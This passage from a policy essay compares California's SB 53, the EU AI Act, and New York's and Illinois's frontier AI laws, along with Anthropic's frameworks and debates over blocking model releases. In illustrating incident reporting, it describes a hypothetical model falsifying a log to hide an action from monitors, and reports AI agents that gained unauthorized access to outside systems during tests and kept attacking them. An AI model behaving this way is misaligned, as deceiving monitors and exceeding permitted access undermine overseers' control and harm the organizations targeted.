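- Within 15 days of discovering a critical safety incident, it reports the incident to the same office. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

California defines catastrophic risk much more broadly than the companies do. Its definition covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve weapons, a loss of control, or crimes or cyberattacks that the model commits without meaningful supervision. A chemical attack that killed 200 people would count under California's definition, but it would fall far short of the thousands of casualties in OpenAI's definition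 of severe harm.

SB 53 also limits one way a company can argue that its model adds little risk. The company may disregard the risk from information that is already public in similar form, such as in a textbook, but a competitor's chatbot or any other general-purpose AI model does not count as a source. Anthropic similarly excluded competitors' models from its baseline in 2023.

Under SB 53, only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which are at most $1 million per violation. For a company with $2 billion in annual revenue, that is about four and a half hours of sales. The company pays the penalty, and the law doesn't make the chief executive or any other officer personally responsible for the framework.

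### The EU's AI Act and its code of practice

The EU's AI Act covers more models than California's law. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold, regardless of the developer's revenue. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. It must also evaluate the model, reduce its systemic risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

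A code of practice fills in the details, mainly in its chapter on safety and security, as GovAI notes. The code is voluntary, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it while Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show its compliance another way.

Companies that sign the code give the Commission's AI Office their safety framework within five business days of adopting it. By the time a model goes on the market, they must also give the office a report explaining why they consider its systemic risks acceptable. They have promised not to proceed if they don't consider the risks acceptable. GovAI finds that Anthropic's Risk Reports contain broadly the information that companies are expected to provide in their reports to the AI Office and in California's quarterly summaries.

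The Commission can demand documents and test a model itself. It can ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model and, if it finds a serious systemic risk, to strengthen its safeguards. The Act calls these requests, but since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that refuse. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $2 billion in revenue could owe $60 million, 60 times California's maximum for one violation.

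### One model under both sets of rules

Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue has signed the EU code. It trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ calculations and plans to sell it in California and Europe, so it has to follow both sets of rules.

A company might choose to promise in its published framework that two outside teams will test whether every new model could help with biological weapons before release. If it then releases a model that only one team has tested, it violates SB 53 by failing to comply with its own framework. But the company could first change the framework to require only one team. On a literal reading of the law, it could then release the model immediately and publish the change up to 30 days later.

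If a company's staff start using a new model for their own work on 1 April, SB 53 does not yet require a transparency report, because the law counts a model as deployed only when the company makes it available to someone outside. If the company sent its last quarterly summary on 31 March, the state may not learn about the internal use until the end of June.

In May, the chief executive has to decide whether to release the model. Tests show that its filters stop 96% of dangerous biology requests. One outside team thinks this is enough and the other doesn't. The chief executive agrees with the first team and approves the release.

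The decision is a private judgement until release day, when the company publishes its transparency report, gives the AI Office its model report, and becomes answerable for what it wrote. In California, it can face a penalty for a false statement about catastrophic risk, such as claiming that the filters stop 99% of requests. But SB 53 exempts statements that a company makes in good faith and that are reasonable under the circumstances, so if the company gives the correct figure and says it considers the filters adequate, the attorney general can't penalize it merely because the chief executive was wrong.

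It is less clear whether the company could leave out the second team's objection. SB 53 requires it to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, but doesn't expressly require it to publish their opinions. A report that quoted only the favourable team might still be misleading. In the EU, the Commission could also challenge the company's judgement by testing the model and asking for better filters.

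Suppose that on 1 July an engineer discovers that the model altered a log during ordinary coding work to hide an action from the company's monitors, and that nobody was hurt. Under California law, this is a critical safety incident only if the deception shows "materially increased catastrophic risk", and the company is the first to judge whether it does. If the company decides that the incident qualifies, it must report it by 16 July.

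The EU code sets deadlines for a first report: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The company has to decide whether a falsified log fits any of these categories. If it decides that the log meets neither California's definition nor the EU's, it might not report the incident to anyone.

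The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents shows how much these definitions can leave out. The agents were being tested, and no injuries were reported. On a plain reading of SB 53, OpenAI would have had to report the break-in only if it caused catastrophic damage, or if the agents had deceived OpenAI itself in a way that was sufficiently dangerous and that the test was not designed to provoke. California's attorney general still sued over the incident months later, but that does not replace a prompt report.

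An employee who thinks the company has wrongly decided not to report an incident can go to the attorney general. SB 53 protects staff who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents if they reasonably believe they are revealing a violation or a specific and substantial danger to the public. If an employee shows that speaking up contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it.

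### New York and Illinois

The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 was tougher than the final law. It would have prohibited a company from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The attorney general could have sought penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

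Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. In March 2026, she signed amendments that brought the bill much closer to California's law. The final text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, omits the prohibition and cuts the maximum penalties to a tenth of the original amounts.

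Hochul had a point, since "unreasonable risk" is as vague as the companies' own thresholds. But the prohibition would have let the state challenge a decision to release a dangerous model. Under the final law, the state can challenge only how the company documented the decision and whether it followed its own rules.

New York still goes further than California in some respects. A company must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one occurred. The state's Department of Financial Services will have an office for the law and can write further rules.

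New York will also prohibit a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, main owners and three contacts, and the law doesn't require any evidence that the model is safe. According to PolicyRisk, the office can fine a company $1,000 a day for a missing or false statement. That is $365,000 a year, which is very little for a company this size.

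Illinois will have a similar filing requirement under SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed in early July 2026. The law's most important addition is a yearly independent audit. Neither California nor New York requires one, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits and the duty to have a safety framework start in 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

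The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state Senate passed, gives auditors access to unredacted documents. They may not have a financial interest in the company, and their pay can't depend on what they find. They assess the company's internal controls, including whether it has given senior staff enough authority to carry out its obligations. The company must publish the audit report, with appropriate redactions, within 30 days of receiving it.

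The lead auditor has to sign the report, but no executive has to. The auditor certifies whether the company substantially complied with the law, not whether its models are safe. If the company releases a model soon after an audit, almost a year may pass before the next one.

| | California SB 53 | EU AI Act and code | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
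| Before or at release | Public report on the model | Report to the AI Office | Public report on the model | Public report on the model |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 2 to 15 days under the code | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
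| Power to stop a release for safety reasons | None | No advance approval, but the Commission can ask for restriction, withdrawal or recall and fine a company that refuses | None | None |

Davis Wright Tremaine regards the three state laws as a de facto national standard, because developers will offer their models in all three states. The federal government could undermine that standard. SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law overrides it, and IAPP describes a White House order that sought to limit state AI laws through lawsuits and cuts in broadband funding.

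### Anthropic's second framework

Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework shortly before SB 53 took effect, although it could have used the RSP as its framework under the law. Anthropic said the document describes how it assesses and reduces the risks of cyberattacks, of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and of AI sabotage and loss of control.

In the RSP, Anthropic gives two reasons for keeping the documents separate. It wants the RSP to focus on its most important protections against catastrophe rather than cover every legal obligation. The RSP also uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense, while laws such as SB 53 define the term by specific numbers of casualties and amounts of damage.

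These reasons are sensible. The compliance framework covers hacking and nuclear weapons, which have no threshold in the RSP. A company might also hesitate to write an ambitious voluntary policy if every sentence could lead to a lawsuit.

But the separation also affects what the state can enforce. California can penalize a company that doesn't follow the framework the law requires it to have. If that framework is the compliance document, Anthropic could break a promise that appears only in the RSP without violating this part of SB 53. It would still have to avoid misleading the public about what it had done.

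Nathan Calvin of Encode called the compliance framework a weaker alternative to the RSP and said it has no binding provisions on internal deployment, thezvi reports. SB 53 allows this, since a company must describe its approach to the risks of internal use but can do so without promising much. Amodei replied that Anthropic needed the flexibility.

Anthropic could answer Calvin by listing the RSP commitments that are also in the compliance framework and explaining why the framework omits the others. Readers could then tell which commitments the attorney general can enforce.

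### What Anthropic has told Congress

Companies also give officials information that no AI safety law requires. On 6 December 2023, Kaplan submitted his *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum* (2023) to a Senate forum on AI risk. He told senators that existing systems posed no imminent danger but that the field should prepare for more powerful ones. He described the RSP, then less than three months old, as a "valuable prototype and test case" for regulation.

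He also said that the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if Anthropic's models outgrew its safety measures. He considered this a strength because the company would have to solve its safety problems before it could resume training.

Kaplan was right about the prototype, because California, New York, Illinois and the EU now require safety frameworks. But the three states did not adopt the pause, and Anthropic gave up its own in February 2026. Some have since debated whether the company ever promised to pause. Kaplan's statement is good evidence that it did, though he didn't mention an exception in the 2023 policy. According to GovAI, the exception allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe.

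Anthropic's 2026 letter to Congress is more troubling. In July, the company had disclosed that Claude gained unauthorized access to outside organizations during tests. In the letter, it said these incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". According to Calvin, it later retreated from this claim. Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled the letter better.

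A misconfigured test can explain how a model reached real computers, but not why it kept attacking them, so a technical mistake and a badly behaved model could both have contributed. The difference matters to legislators because a company can fix a faulty test environment in days, but nobody knows how to guarantee that a model will behave well.

A California incident report must give the date, a plain description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use. Anthropic's letter had no required contents, so the company could choose which explanation to emphasize. Legislators would be better off with the model's logs, or an outside assessor's account of them, along with the company's interpretation.

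### What Anthropic has told investors

Anthropic had stronger legal reasons to be careful in its share prospectus, where it disclosed the acceleration in its research and the decision that it had met its research threshold. Under US securities law, investors who lose money can sue over a prospectus that contains a materially false statement or omits an important fact. The company can be liable even for an honest mistake. The chief executive, the senior finance officers and most of the directors must sign the filing and can be personally liable unless they investigated with reasonable care. This liability may help explain why Anthropic disclosed the threshold decision in the prospectus when it hadn't announced it separately.

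These rules protect investors, not people a model might harm. SB 53, by contrast, excludes a fall in share value from its definition of damage. US regulators can also suspend a share offering if the prospectus is misleading, while SB 53 gives California no equivalent power over models.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that it calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but nobody can enforce it in court.

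The committee changes little at OpenAI and Anthropic, whose boards already had safety committees. The auditor could matter more, because Illinois won't require audits until 2028. Amodei thinks the accord resembles his own proposal to place outside evaluators inside companies with access similar to employees'.

The accord could have some indirect legal force. If a company falsely claimed in public that an auditor had approved its controls against catastrophic risk, California could treat the claim as a misleading statement about how the company manages that risk. A company that admitted it had never hired an auditor would be violating only the accord.

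### Who should be able to block a model

In June 2026, Amodei called for the US government to have the power to block model releases, and he says he was attacked intensely for it. His November essay proposes federal legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of the frontier. A regulator that could block only releases couldn't enforce the last two, because a company can use an unreleased model to build its successor. Amodei's proposal therefore also covers internal use and training. Pachocki has also called for frameworks that auditors or governments can enforce.

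Between the two essays, a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress leaked, and it was less bold. Calvin objected that it would override significant parts of state law, apparently including any power for states to block dangerous models. He also objected that it would set an enormously high bar for the federal government to block a model. thezvi thought the bill wasn't clearly better than passing no bill. Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled this better too.

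The effect of giving a government the power to block a release depends largely on who has to prove what. The five-team exercise with Claude Mythos 5.1 left it unclear whether the model could replace a rare specialist. On this evidence, a regulator that had to prove the model was likely to cause a catastrophe would fail, and so would Anthropic if it had to prove the model could not help build a novel weapon. The first rule would almost never stop a release, while the second might stop nearly every frontier model.

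Opponents reject such powers under either rule. CBS News reports that David Sacks thinks AI companies should manage the safety risks themselves. Trump has emphasized AI's economic benefits and called the idea that it endangers humanity a "hoax". Others argue that restrictions would let China overtake the United States.

Sacks can point to companies that have held models back without a government order, and to Anthropic's decision to delay its next training run. Company staff also know their models better than officials do, though government testers have narrowed that gap. But self-management does not protect against the least careful company, and Anthropic and OpenAI say competition limits how much they can slow down alone. An enforceable rule would at least apply to all American developers at once.

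The argument about China is harder to answer, and Amodei accepts much of it. He thinks a general halt is infeasible and that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He would combine slower development with restrictions on chip exports and a safety agreement with China.

The strength of this argument depends on what the government blocks. If it blocks only a public release, the company loses revenue, but the country can still use the model for defence. If it blocks training for a year, there is no model to use, and a Chinese competitor can spend that year catching up. A power to block training therefore needs a stronger justification and shorter time limits than a power to block releases, even though some of the worst known incidents happened before any release.
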